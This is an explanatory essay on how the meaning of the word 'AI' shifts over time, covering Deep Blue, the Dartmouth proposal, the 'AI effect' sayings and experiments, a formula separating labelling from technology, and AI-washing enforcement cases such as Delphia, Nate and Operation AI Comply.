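# How changing uses of the word AI affect risk perception, measures of progress and safety rules

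## What does the word AI refer to, and how does its use shift?

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually means computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as playing chess, recognising faces or holding a conversation. It also refers to the research field that builds them. There is no agreed test for which programs count as AI. Researchers, companies, lawmakers and the public apply the term to different things, and their usage changes over time. As a result, the number of AI products, the number of AI accidents recorded each year and the scope of a law about AI can change even when the systems themselves have not.

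IBM has changed its answer on whether Deep Blue, the chess computer it built in the 1990s, is AI. Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and beat him in a rematch in May 1997. In the frequently asked questions on its website for the matches, IBM said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Today, an explainer on IBM's website, *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence*, lists Deep Blue as a "chess-playing supercomputer AI", next to the Netflix recommendation engine. IBM retired Deep Blue after the rematch, so improvements to the machine don't explain the change.

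The claim that Deep Blue did not use AI annoyed people in the field. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, argued that if any technique deserves to be called AI, Deep Blue's does. The program ran a minimax search: it looked ahead through possible moves and replies, assumed that each side would choose what was best for itself, and picked the move with the best guaranteed result. It could not follow every line to the end of the game, so it used a rule of thumb (a "heuristic evaluation function") to score the positions where it stopped. Alpha-beta pruning let it skip lines that could not change its choice. AI researchers added the scoring and the pruning to an older minimax algorithm in the 1950s.

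Korf granted that IBM's answer was true if AI meant simulating human thought, as the company seemed to assume, because no human examines 200 million positions a second. But he suspected that concern for reputation better explained the answer. Researchers had been promising a champion chess machine within ten years since about 1960, the term AI had fallen out of favor, and IBM treated the matches as marketing. He noted that IBM credited "expert systems", programs built from specialists' knowledge, for part of Deep Blue's success, and that its evidence was the opening book, a rote table of moves. He guessed that IBM chose this term because it sounded better to the public.

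### One name for unlike problems

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for support for ten men to spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They based the project on the conjecture that people can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

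They listed seven topics under that conjecture. The first three were writing programs that make full use of existing computers, getting a computer to use language, and arranging networks of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. The fourth was a mathematical theory of the size of a calculation, which would separate efficient methods from trying every answer in turn. The last three were machines that improve themselves, forming abstractions from sensory data, and the idea that creative thinking is competent thinking with some guided randomness added. The topics had no method in common, and only the conjecture connected them. The size of a calculation, for example, now belongs to complexity theory, a branch of theoretical computer science that one can study without caring whether machines think.

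John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a summer project there. *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), which he wrote from memory without checking documents, explains why. He and Claude Shannon, who also proposed the project, had been collecting papers for a volume on automata, and Shannon wanted a modest title that did not hint at machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the submitted papers pedestrian, so for the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast" with a name that stated the goal openly. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who arrived with a working program when most of the others had only theories, kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years. By McCarthy's account, the summer produced no real joint work, and people who already had an approach mostly kept to it.

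The linguist Emily Bender rejects the term altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes it as a marketing term from the start, used to present diverse problems to a funder as one project and to set that project apart from cybernetics, the neighbouring work of Norbert Wiener and his colleagues. McCarthy's recollection supports her claim that the problems were diverse and, to some extent, her claim that the name was a marketing term. He does not mention Wiener there, and he presents the name as a statement of the field's long-term goal, though it could have been both. Her observation that the term still covers a wide range is hard to dispute, since people now use "AI" for programs that predict the shape of a protein, translate text, transcribe speech, recommend films, match photographs of the same face and generate images.

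### Rules, learning and general-purpose models

Much of the variety comes from how a program gets its behaviour. In rule-based software, people write the rules. Such software includes both ordinary office programs and some of the best-known programs in the history of AI. A database that lists every customer who bought a product last month is rule-based, and few people would call it intelligent. ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, was also rule-based. It swapped "I" and "you" in the user's sentence and added a stock phrase, so that a complaint came back as a question. The builders of early expert systems for medical diagnosis wrote rules that encoded what doctors knew, and the programs applied them to a patient's symptoms to draw conclusions.

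Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with patterns that a program finds in examples. To build a spam filter, people first label a large set of emails as spam or not spam. A learning algorithm then adjusts a model until its guesses match the labels. The filter sorts new emails by the patterns it found, which its makers may never have written down. Other kinds of machine learning don't use labels. For example, a robot arm can learn to grasp objects by trial and error, guided by a reward signal.

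Most such systems do one job, but a general-purpose model does many. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a vast body of text by predicting what comes next, and one trained model can then translate, summarise, write software and answer questions. How general such a system looks depends on how finely one divides its tasks. IBM classes ChatGPT as "narrow" AI because it performs the single task of text-based chat, but someone who uses it to check a contract and fix a program would count more than one task.

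A definition of AI can be based on the technique a system uses, the task it performs, or its likeness to humans. Deep Blue is a good test case for these definitions.

If AI is defined by technique, a plain minimax chess program doesn't count when the definition requires learning from data, but does when it includes heuristic search, which was the core of Korf's case. The choice still matters, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use such a program as an example of software that may fall outside the EU's AI Act.

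If AI is defined by the tasks a system performs, Deep Blue easily qualifies, because chess was one of the field's original problems. The difficulty is deciding which tasks count. Bender asks whether a system qualifies when it does something that previously only people could do, or only when it can do anything people can do, and who decides what people can do. Under the first criterion, long division would once have counted.

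A machine can behave like a person without thinking like one. Deep Blue did not choose its moves the way a human does, so it fails a test of humanlike thought. It arguably passes a test of humanlike behaviour, since IBM's *Deep Blue* quotes C. J. Tan of the IBM team as saying "we programmed it to play like a grandmaster". IBM's "no" and Korf's "yes" were both defensible because they used the same word to answer different questions.

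### Researchers and policy documents

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) used two surveys of AI researchers and a reading of policy documents to examine whether the people who build AI and the people who write rules for it share a definition. They borrowed a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which sorts definitions by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether the standard is human performance or an ideal, such as sound inference or success at a specified goal.

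In the first survey 98 researchers saw pictures and descriptions of six devices and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each was an AI-based technology. These are the shares who agreed at least somewhat:

| Device | Share of researchers who called it AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automated licence-plate reader | 80% |
| Software that compares police booking photos | 74% |
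| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Forward-looking infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

So researchers mostly agree on which systems count as AI, except for the vacuum cleaner, but officials do not always agree with them. In earlier work on surveillance rules, members of the same team found that city employees did not regard licence-plate readers or photo-comparison software as AI or machine learning, though both use recognition techniques that AI researchers developed.

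The researchers agreed on cases but not on how to define AI. When the survey asked them for their own definitions, only 18 responded, and 13 of those definitions (72 percent) used an ideal standard. The two coders who sorted the definitions initially agreed on just 56 percent of them. The second survey, which is better evidence, offered 86 researchers four definitions, one of each type, and 65 percent picked one with an ideal standard.

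To study policy definitions, the team examined 40 English-language documents on AI ethics and governance published by governments, companies and non-profit groups between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen of them made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the others, 57 percent compared machines with human thought or behaviour. A cruder check, a search for the word "human", gave a similar result. The word appeared in 62 percent of the policy definitions and 28 percent of the researchers' own.

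Krafft and colleagues warned that policy relying on definitions built on human likeness may overlook systems already in use, because such definitions fit hypothetical future machines best. The gap they measured is real but moderate, reflecting majorities on each side. The warning goes further than their data, since they did not check whether documents with human-like definitions neglected existing systems. Few products could hold an open-ended conversation in 2019, but many now can, so a human-likeness definition now covers some of the most widely used software. The warning still applies to systems such as licence-plate readers, which that definition leaves out.

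### Counting what people call AI

Three terms describe shifts in how people use the word AI. The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task or technique AI, or a sign of intelligence, once machines do it well. AI washing is claiming that a product or firm uses AI when it does not, or that it uses more advanced AI than it does. AI denial is claiming that a product or decision does not use AI when it does.

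Whether a statement is AI washing or AI denial depends on how AI is defined. IBM's answer about Deep Blue is AI denial if heuristic search counts as AI, but true if AI means simulating human thought. Studying change over time therefore requires a fixed definition: a stated test of what counts as AI, applied unchanged over the whole period. The definition need not be the best one.

With such a test in hand, some simple arithmetic separates the machines from the word. Take all the systems in some collection, say the software products on sale in one country. Let A be the number that meet the fixed definition and N the number that do not. Let s be the share of the A systems that people call AI, and f the share of the N systems that people call AI anyway. The labelled count, meaning the number of things that go by the name, is then

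labelled count = s × A + f × N

The AI effect and AI denial both lower s. AI washing raises f, as does honest but loose use of the word. The numbers in the next table are invented, only to show how the formula behaves.

| Invented case | A | N | s | f | s × A | f × N | Labelled count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 9,000 | 40% | 2% | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| The word becomes fashionable | 1,000 | 9,000 | 70% | 10% | 700 | 900 | 1,600 |
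| AI spreads but loses the name | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% | 2% | 400 | 160 | 560 |

In the fashionable case, the count nearly triples, from 580 to 1,600, although nobody has built anything new. More than half of the products now sold as AI do not meet the fixed definition. In the last row, which also starts from 580, the number of real AI systems doubles, but people recognise only half as large a share of them, so the number of real systems labelled as AI stays at 400. The total count falls by 20, to 560, because there are fewer ordinary products left to mislabel.

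A small change in f can affect the count more than a large change in s. In the example, raising s by one percentage point adds 10 to the starting count, while raising f by one point adds 90, because ordinary software is nine times as common as AI. Wherever most products are not AI, a slight rise in the word's popularity will affect the count more than a good deal of real change.

Someone who knew all four quantities at two dates could divide the change in the count exactly into a part due to the technology and a part due to wording. The technology part is the change in A times the average of the old and new s, plus the change in N times the average f. The wording part is the change in s times the average A, plus the change in f times the average N. From the starting point to the fashionable case, wording accounts for the whole rise of 1,020, with 300 from s and 720 from f. From the starting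 point to the last row, technology adds 280 and wording subtracts 300.

Usually only the count is published, and four unknown figures cannot be worked out from one number. An audit helps if it samples both products that carry the AI label and products that don't. Checking only labelled products shows how many are mislabelled, but not how many AI systems go by some other name. In the last row of the table, an inspector who examined every labelled product would find 400 genuine systems and miss the other 1,600. Finding those means sampling products whose makers never mention AI, which costs more because genuine cases are rarer there.

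Using the formula also requires defining what counts as one system. If a thousand products run on the same language model, A may rise by one or by a thousand, so the fixed definition must specify which before counting starts. There is also no single s for everyone. The researchers in Krafft's survey and the city employees in the earlier study would produce very different counts for the same police equipment.

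## Do solved problems stop being called AI?

Computer scientists have complained since at least the 1970s that their field gets no credit for its successes, because people stop calling a program AI once it works. If this "AI effect" is strong, it lowers s, the share of genuine AI systems that people call AI, and lowers it most for the systems that work best. A count of things called AI would then understate how far the technology had advanced.

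### The sayings and their dates

In *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) traced the idea through its many wordings. The earliest dates from 1971, when the British researcher Donald Michie credited the American researcher Bertram Raphael with the remark that AI is a collective name for problems that people can't yet solve properly by computer. The remark describes a research field by its open problems, which leave the field once they are solved, so it need not be a complaint.

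The grievance appears in 1979. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of the field, described a chorus of critics who met each new success, such as a program that played good checkers, with "but that's not thinking". In the same year Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Shorter versions, many of them anonymous, followed in the 1980s. They differ on what costs a program the name:

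| Date | Saying | What costs a program the name |
|---|---|---|
| May 1982 | "If it's useful, it isn't AI" (anonymous) | Usefulness |
| September 1982 | "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" (anonymous) | A clear explanation |
| May 1983 | If you know what you're doing, or find out, it isn't AI any more (Beau Sheil) | A clear explanation |
| 1984 | "If it works, it isn't AI" (anonymous) | Success |
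| April 1985 | An AI idea that becomes a useful system is, in some sense, no longer AI (Roger Schank and Larry Hunter) | Usefulness |
| June 1985 | Thoroughly solved problems become "just another computer program" (Severo Ornstein) | Success |

A program can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The expert systems of the 1980s ran on rules that people had written and could read, yet companies sold them as AI. Today's neural networks work, but nobody can work out their methods by reading the numbers inside them.

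The version that authors now quote most respectfully, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually credited to John McCarthy. Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman all attribute it to him in well-known books, and all three cite the same 2012 article by Moshe Vardi. The earliest attribution O'Toole could find is by Bertrand Meyer in October 2011, after McCarthy's death. McCarthy may well have said it, but the record starts too late to show whether he did. Similarly, "If it works, it isn't AI" had no named author in 1984 but was credited to a famous one, Edward Feigenbaum, by 1988.

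### Tesler was talking about intelligence

In *CV*, a page of his adages and coinages, Tesler wrote that Hofstadter had misquoted him and that what he said, around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He meant that people who define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe is unique to humans have to conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence. Garry Kasparov quoted Tesler's wording correctly in 2017.

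The misquotation is a claim about what people call AI, so it can be checked against how they use the term. Read literally, it implies that no working product is AI, which is false wherever people call a working product AI. That usage doesn't refute Tesler's own sentence, because someone can call ChatGPT AI every day and still deny that it is intelligent.

The two claims also have different implications for the labelled count. If people decide that chess takes no intelligence but still call chess programs AI, s doesn't change. It falls only when they stop calling the programs AI. Evidence that people are defensive about human intelligence is therefore weak evidence that AI products lose their label, and a product keeping its label doesn't show that anyone thinks it is intelligent. Most of the sayings of the 1980s are about the label, but the critics McCorduck and Tesler described were talking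 about thought.

### When someone explains the program

ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot that replied like a psychotherapist, shows how an explanation can remove the impression of intelligence. Its users' reactions shocked its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, who knew how simple the program was. He had already written in his paper on ELIZA that when someone explains such a program plainly, the magic disappears and the observer decides he could have written it himself.

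In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), the historian Thomas Haigh quotes the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, who wrote that most internet chatbots used canned scripts triggered by keywords, just as ELIZA did, and that "Chatbots of this kind are not AI". Users who took ELIZA seriously and researchers who groaned at its successors saw much the same behaviour, but the researchers knew it came from a script.

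ELIZA never solved the problem of conversation, so it was not demoted for succeeding. Explaining how the program worked showed that something was missing, and the demotion is hard to object to in this case.

If explaining how a system works makes people less willing to call it AI, systems that nobody can explain in detail should keep the label for longer. Neural networks are an example. In *Between the Booms* (2024), an earlier column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh points out that the weights in large statistical systems trained on masses of data don't correspond to specific pieces of knowledge in any documented way. But a general description of a system is sometimes enough for a sceptic to reject the label. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom Haigh also quotes, thinks "applied statistics" would have been a better name for the whole field.

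### When the problem moves to another discipline

A symbolic algebra program works on formulas instead of numbers. It can factor x² − 1 into (x − 1)(x + 1), or differentiate x² to get 2x. Getting computers to do this was an early goal of AI research. According to O'Toole, researchers made such progress with factoring, differentiation and integration that the subject stopped being part of AI and became a subfield of algorithm design and analysis.

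Algebra may have moved out of AI because, once a dependable procedure exists, the remaining questions are how fast it runs and whether it always gives the right answer, which people who study algorithms ask about every procedure. This could happen without anyone thinking less of algebra. However, O'Toole tells the story in only a few sentences, without dates or a count of papers or courses, and remarks that the attitude behind it may be obsolete.

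Under some definitions of AI, solved problems leave the field automatically. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people, for the moment, do better. (Haigh quotes the definition with "machines" in place of "people", evidently a slip.) By Rich's definition, a problem stops being part of AI once computers do better than people at it, without any prejudice against machines.

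Subjects also move into AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig built their 1995 textbook around the idea of an agent, a system that acts on incomplete information to get the best likely result. Haigh notes that this brought AI closer to economics and operations research, which also studied search and optimisation but had not featured in AI textbooks. Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues also note in *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that machine learning is intertwined with statistics, optimisation and probability theory, which people did not always consider close to AI.

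A technique can also drop out of AI because people think it has failed, rather than because it has succeeded. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a neural network with a single layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Haigh found that by the 1980s AI textbooks had dropped neural networks.

### Renaming in the AI winter

An AI winter is a period when the field loses funding and interest. Many histories describe two, one in the 1970s and one after the expert-system boom of the 1980s. In another of his columns for Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the first never happened, because the AI research community grew steadily through the 1970s. The real winter, he says, was a two-decade slump after the 1980s bubble burst. Bender, by contrast, points to funding cuts that followed critical reports in the United States in 1966 and in Britain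 in 1973. Both may be right, since a funder can cut one programme while the field as a whole grows.

The best-documented renaming happened during the later slump. Haigh writes that in the 1980s people used the term "expert system" for anything that automated a complex process with encoded rules. When the fashion passed, investors stopped funding AI startups, and groups inside large companies could no longer win resources by associating themselves with AI. Some of them carried on under other names. During the 1990s the industry sold the same basic idea under the name "business logic", and rule-based automation became central to network security. Researchers who worked on neural networks mostly called their field machine learning.

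Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its lowest point around 1999. Useful products appeared in the same years. In 1996 NCR built a neural-network digit recogniser from Bell Labs into its cheque-reading machines, and by the end of the decade Dragon NaturallySpeaking could transcribe continuous speech on a home computer. The fall in attendance is some of the best evidence that use of the label "AI" once declined, although it counts researchers at AI events and does not directly show what customers called the software.

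Still, the researchers and firms dropped the name because AI had disappointed people, whereas the sayings attribute such changes to success. They dropped it for good and bad work alike. Nobody had to understand a rule engine better, or solve a new problem with it, before calling it business logic.

A successful technology that isn't called AI may never have had the name, as IBM's speech research shows. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, classed its own speech-recognition programme of the 1970s as AI. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM worked on the same task by estimating which words tend to follow which, and IBM did not think of that work as AI. So although few people called dictation software AI in 1999, its success may not be the reason. IBM later used the AI label for Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by statistical matching of phrases.

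Some vendors still avoided the term AI after the winter ended. TechTarget's *AI winter*, a trade-press explainer last updated in May 2019, mentions vendors who called features "predictive" rather than "artificially intelligent" in the hope of preventing another winter. They were worried about public unease over automated decisions, which again has little to do with whether a problem had been solved.

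### When people redefine what is human

Tesler's explanation was psychological, and two psychologists at Stanford University, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, have tested a similar one. They became interested when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was beating the world's best players. They thought people who discussed the news seemed defensive and kept turning to what the program couldn't yet do. Social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with other groups, could explain this reaction. If AI is now one of those other groups, people may put more weight on whatever still sets humans apart.

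*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a test of this using a list of 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, including logic, language, memory and recognising faces. The other ten, including humour, morality, love and having relationships, seemed distinctive to humans. A survey of 200 people confirmed the split. They rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

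In the main experiment, half of about 800 participants read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. All of them then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings than those who had read about trees. Santoro and Monin named this the AI effect, giving the phrase a new meaning.

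Follow-up experiments tested other explanations. One checked whether describing any non-human thing in human terms had the same effect, and another checked whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In a third, just mentioning AI advances raised the ratings. The five studies, including the initial survey, had 5,111 participants in total.

Santoro and Monin had also expected ratings of the shared attributes, such as logic and language, to fall, but the ratings did not fall. As Santoro put it, people "didn't say logic is less central to human nature". They rated love and morality as more essential instead. This counts against a simple reading of Tesler, in which people disown each ability as machines acquire it. The ratings also measured how essential an attribute is to being human, not intelligence or whether a program deserves to be called AI. Someone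 could rate humour as more essential to being human and think as highly of a chess program as before.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but Cha, Baek and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020). Their preliminary study indicated that a machine's defeat of a Go champion threatened people's view of rationality as a human strength. In the main studies, people prompted to compare humans with machines were more inclined to treat emotional responsiveness as uniquely human.

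*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025), by Xu and colleagues, reports results closer to Tesler's claim. In three experiments with 920 people, those who saw robots as having more agency, roughly the ability to think and act for themselves, rated agency as less essential to humanity. A sense that robots threaten human distinctiveness accounted for the drop. Santoro and Monin looked for this kind of drop and didn't find it. Perhaps it occurs only when a particular trait is challenged directly, which a general article about AI doesn't do, but no experiment has compared the two.

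People can also come to see humans and machines as more alike. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that automated agents with social and emotional abilities led people to credit the agents with humanlike minds, and then to judge real people as less human. When the agents had abilities incompatible with being human, people contrasted humans with machines instead. Taken together, the experiments make it likely that news about machines changes how people describe humanity, but the direction of the change differs between experiments, and none of them measured use of the word AI.

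### What the counts can show

Most of the evidence that solved problems stop being called AI is still testimony, and most of the named people on O'Toole's list worked in AI or computing. They had an interest in the idea because it attributes the field's short list of successes to relabeling rather than poor results. Haigh gives a less flattering explanation, that for much of the twentieth century AI techniques that impressed people on toy problems failed on practical ones, so there were few solved problems to rename.

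Researchers also sometimes continued to count their successes as AI. In 1994, in the middle of the AI winter, Haigh, then a student, interviewed David Brée, the professor who led the AI group at Manchester University. Brée described AI as mostly "thrashing around", but with perhaps three "islands of success", the most recent being neural networks.

A good test, which nobody seems to have run, would start with a list of tasks that AI researchers were working on in, say, 1975, including those they never solved. It would record when each task was solved, if ever, and what share of writers called it AI over time. If the sayings are right, the share should fall after a task is solved and stay level for the unsolved tasks. Without the unsolved tasks for comparison, a general loss of interest in AI would look the same as the AI effect.

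The closest evidence is a count of topics. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used keywords to sort papers from two leading AI conferences between 1997 and 2017, and documents dating back to 1970 from AITopics, an archive kept by the field's American association. In both sources, heuristic search and knowledge representation declined while machine learning rose. This could mean that older techniques were no longer being called AI.

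But the figures for each year add up to 100 percent, so growth in one topic lowers the others' shares. Suppose a conference has 100 papers on search out of 500 in one year and 150 out of 1,500 some years later. Search's share falls from 20 to 10 percent even though the number of search papers rises by 50. The count also covers only papers published in AI venues, so it would miss work that had stopped being called AI and moved elsewhere.

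Word counts have a different weakness, which is that they don't show which systems the words refer to. Haigh reproduces a chart of how often phrases appear in Google's collection of digitised books, in which "machine learning" climbs steeply during the 2010s and overtakes both "artificial intelligence" and "computer science". This fits his account of researchers who preferred the newer name, but the chart would look the same if people were writing more about a new subject.

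Many technologies kept the label "AI" after they succeeded, including machine translation, transcription and face matching, which are all on Bender's list of things that people call AI. Licence-plate readers are a mixed case, since most of the researchers in Krafft's survey called them AI and the city employees did not.

The chatbots that Wooldridge excluded from AI ran on scripts, while the ones now called AI run on large language models. People have therefore not changed their minds about the same machine. The change still fits poorly with the sayings that solved problems stop being called AI, because conversation gained the label as machines became much better at it. Deep Blue is a clearer case, since IBM now calls it AI and the computer has not changed since 1997.

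### Has the effect weakened since 2022?

New systems now keep the AI label after they succeed, a change that began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In a book published in 2021, Wooldridge reported that the term could still annoy specialists in machine learning, many of whom took it to stand for a string of failures. Haigh thinks this was already untrue when the book came out. He observes that the computer industry usually invents new names to make old ideas exciting, but here it put an old name on new technology. He credits popular culture, because "machine learning" sounds technical while everyone knows artificial intelligence from films. This is a historian's judgment, and he offers no test of it, but the renaming of the 1990s has clearly reversed.

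It is much less clear whether people have become more willing to see intelligence in machines. Monin told Simmons in 2023 that people still dismissed each advance as "just mimicry and pattern matching", and he expected the effect he and Santoro had measured to be growing. But their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Monin and Santoro ask whether people who routinely use such tools still feel threatened by them. Answering that would require asking comparable people the same questions before and after 2022, and no one seems to have done so.

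Older systems may also be losing the name AI as people come to use it mainly for generative systems. Haigh reports that anyone at his university who mentions artificial intelligence almost certainly means the generative kind, which produces text or images, and that other promising uses of neural networks, such as protein folding and drug screening, now get less attention. This is one professor's impression of one campus. If it holds more widely, s has risen for chatbots and fallen for spam filters and cheque readers, and researchers would have to ask people about each of these systems separately to detect the change.

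## How does ordinary software come to be sold as AI?

It costs a company almost nothing to describe its software as AI, and outsiders can rarely check whether the description is accurate. Customers see what a product does, but a trained model, a list of hand-written rules or a person in a call centre can produce the same result. When the description brings in money, some firms will use it for products that contain no AI by any ordinary definition. This practice, known as AI washing, raises f, the share of ordinary products that people call AI.

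### Who rewards the label

Start-ups often need investors before they have many customers. Nisli (2026) argues that in venture capital the AI label has become a "pricing mechanism", with higher valuations for bolder claims. Start-ups that mention AI attract 15 to 50 percent more investment than those that don't, according to a 2019 report by MMC Ventures, a London venture-capital firm. The figure is often repeated, including in *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025). But AI start-ups may raise more because computing power and specialists are expensive, so the figure doesn't show how much investment the word itself attracts.

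For companies on the stock market, the reward is a higher share price. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, found that shares in US public companies do slightly better over the three days around a quarterly earnings call with investors when managers talk more about AI on the call. Employing more AI staff makes no difference in those three days. The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper gives 0.25 basis point (0.0025 percent) for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk, while a later conference poster of the same title gives 0.2 percent, which is 80 times as large. The smaller figure looks like a unit error, because such a small movement would be very hard to detect.

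John Butters, an analyst at the data company FactSet, found the opposite pattern in a simpler comparison. Emerging Europe's *Plug and pray* reports that he counted a record 331 earnings calls that mentioned AI in one autumn season, and that the firms mentioning it gained less than those that didn't. Both findings could be right, because Butters compared different companies, whereas Li compared each company with itself and adjusted for its finances. But Butters's result makes it unlikely that saying "AI" automatically brings a company a large reward.

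Who talks about AI, and when, is better evidence of motive. Li found that after ChatGPT's release, companies whose chief executives had the most personal wealth tied to the share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies whose chief executives had the least. AI staffing barely differed between the two groups. Li also reports in a poster that firms sharply increased their AI talk on earnings calls held within a week of selling new shares, again with no increase in AI staff. A company's technology is unlikely to improve that suddenly just before a share sale.

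Companies also use AI claims to attract customers, including other businesses. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), seven of the last eight AI-washing cases from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, involved claims made to other businesses.

Some writers also use "AI washing" to describe executives blaming layoffs on AI. The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing* covers both uses. Here the term doesn't include false reasons for layoffs, because they aren't claims about what is in a product.

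### What the buyer gets instead

Some products sold as AI contain none. CMG Media Corporation and two smaller marketing firms sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which they marketed as AI-powered. They allegedly told customers that it would pick up relevant conversations from people's smart devices and use them to aim advertisements at a chosen area. The FTC alleges that the firms had no such tool, collected no voice data, and instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The firms settled in May 2026. DLA Piper reports that the proposed orders, which then went out for public comment, require them to pay $930,000 in total, which the FTC intends to use for refunds.

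The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what US firms tell investors, brought two earlier cases. From 2019 to 2023 the investment adviser Delphia claimed to use its clients' data to "make our artificial intelligence smarter" at picking companies. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the AI and machine-learning capabilities it claimed. Another adviser, Global Predictions, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both firms settled in March 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. Both accepted a censure, and Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000.

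The regulators didn't need a definition of AI in these cases because they could check specific statements, such as Delphia's claim that its AI used client data. Vaguer claims are harder to prove false. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) classifies rebranding a rules-based workflow as "AI-powered" as a fictitious claim. But a vendor could reply that the expert systems of the 1980s also ran on rules and were called AI. Such rebranding is probably much more common than the enforcement record suggests, because it costs little and gives regulators few specific statements to disprove.

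Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases on any retail website "without human intervention", except in certain edge cases. According to the indictment, which the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York summarised in April 2025, the share of purchases that the app automated was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed them by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate and told employees it was a trade secret.

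He had also assured an investor that Nate was "an intelligent machine" and "not a bot", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Before the 2021 holiday season he allegedly had engineers build ordinary bots to handle some orders. Nate did have some AI. Saniger had bought the technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases reliably. An inspector who asked only whether the company had AI would have passed it.

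Prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud over more than $40 million of investment, and the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) describes a parallel civil case. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reported in July 2025 that the SEC had not yet been able to serve him with its complaint, apparently because he lives in Spain, and that the indictment was still the only filing in the criminal case. He is presumed innocent.

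Other firms sell genuine AI but exaggerate what it can do. The FTC brought several such cases in Operation AI Comply, a set of five actions announced in September 2024, and in later enforcement. Everything-PR's *What Is Operation AI Comply?* lists settlements with DoNotPay, Evolv, Workado, Growth Cave and Air AI. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53 percent of the time on general writing, because the underlying model was suited to academic text. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars accuracy claims without evidence but imposes no fine. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000.

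Workado's detector is AI under most fixed definitions, so a count of AI products should include it. Exaggeration misleads people about how good AI systems are, while fictitious AI and hidden human labour can also make that count too high.

### Enforcement in 2026

Lawyers disagree about how many AI-washing cases the FTC has brought. DLA Piper counts the Active Listening case as the thirteenth since 2024. Fleischaker (2026), writing for Holland & Knight in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they count different things, and it is unclear what qualifies as AI washing. One of the original five actions, for example, was against Rytr, whose AI writing tool worked. The FTC objected that people could use it to produce fake reviews. In December 2025 the agency reopened that case and cancelled the order.

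A case against an AI company may also have nothing to do with whether its AI is real. In August 2026, for example, the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) announced a settled action against an AI start-up and its founder over alleged misstatements about projected revenue, valuation and customer demand.

Outright scams use the promise of AI only to attract victims. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reports on an SEC suit against two shell entities that allegedly impersonated advisers at well-known financial firms, recruited more than 300 investors through WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million. The AI trading signals they advertised never existed. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) puts losses from fake AI stock-trading schemes at more than $15 million. Counting these schemes as AI washing makes the practice look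 more common, but they are little help in understanding companies that sell working software.

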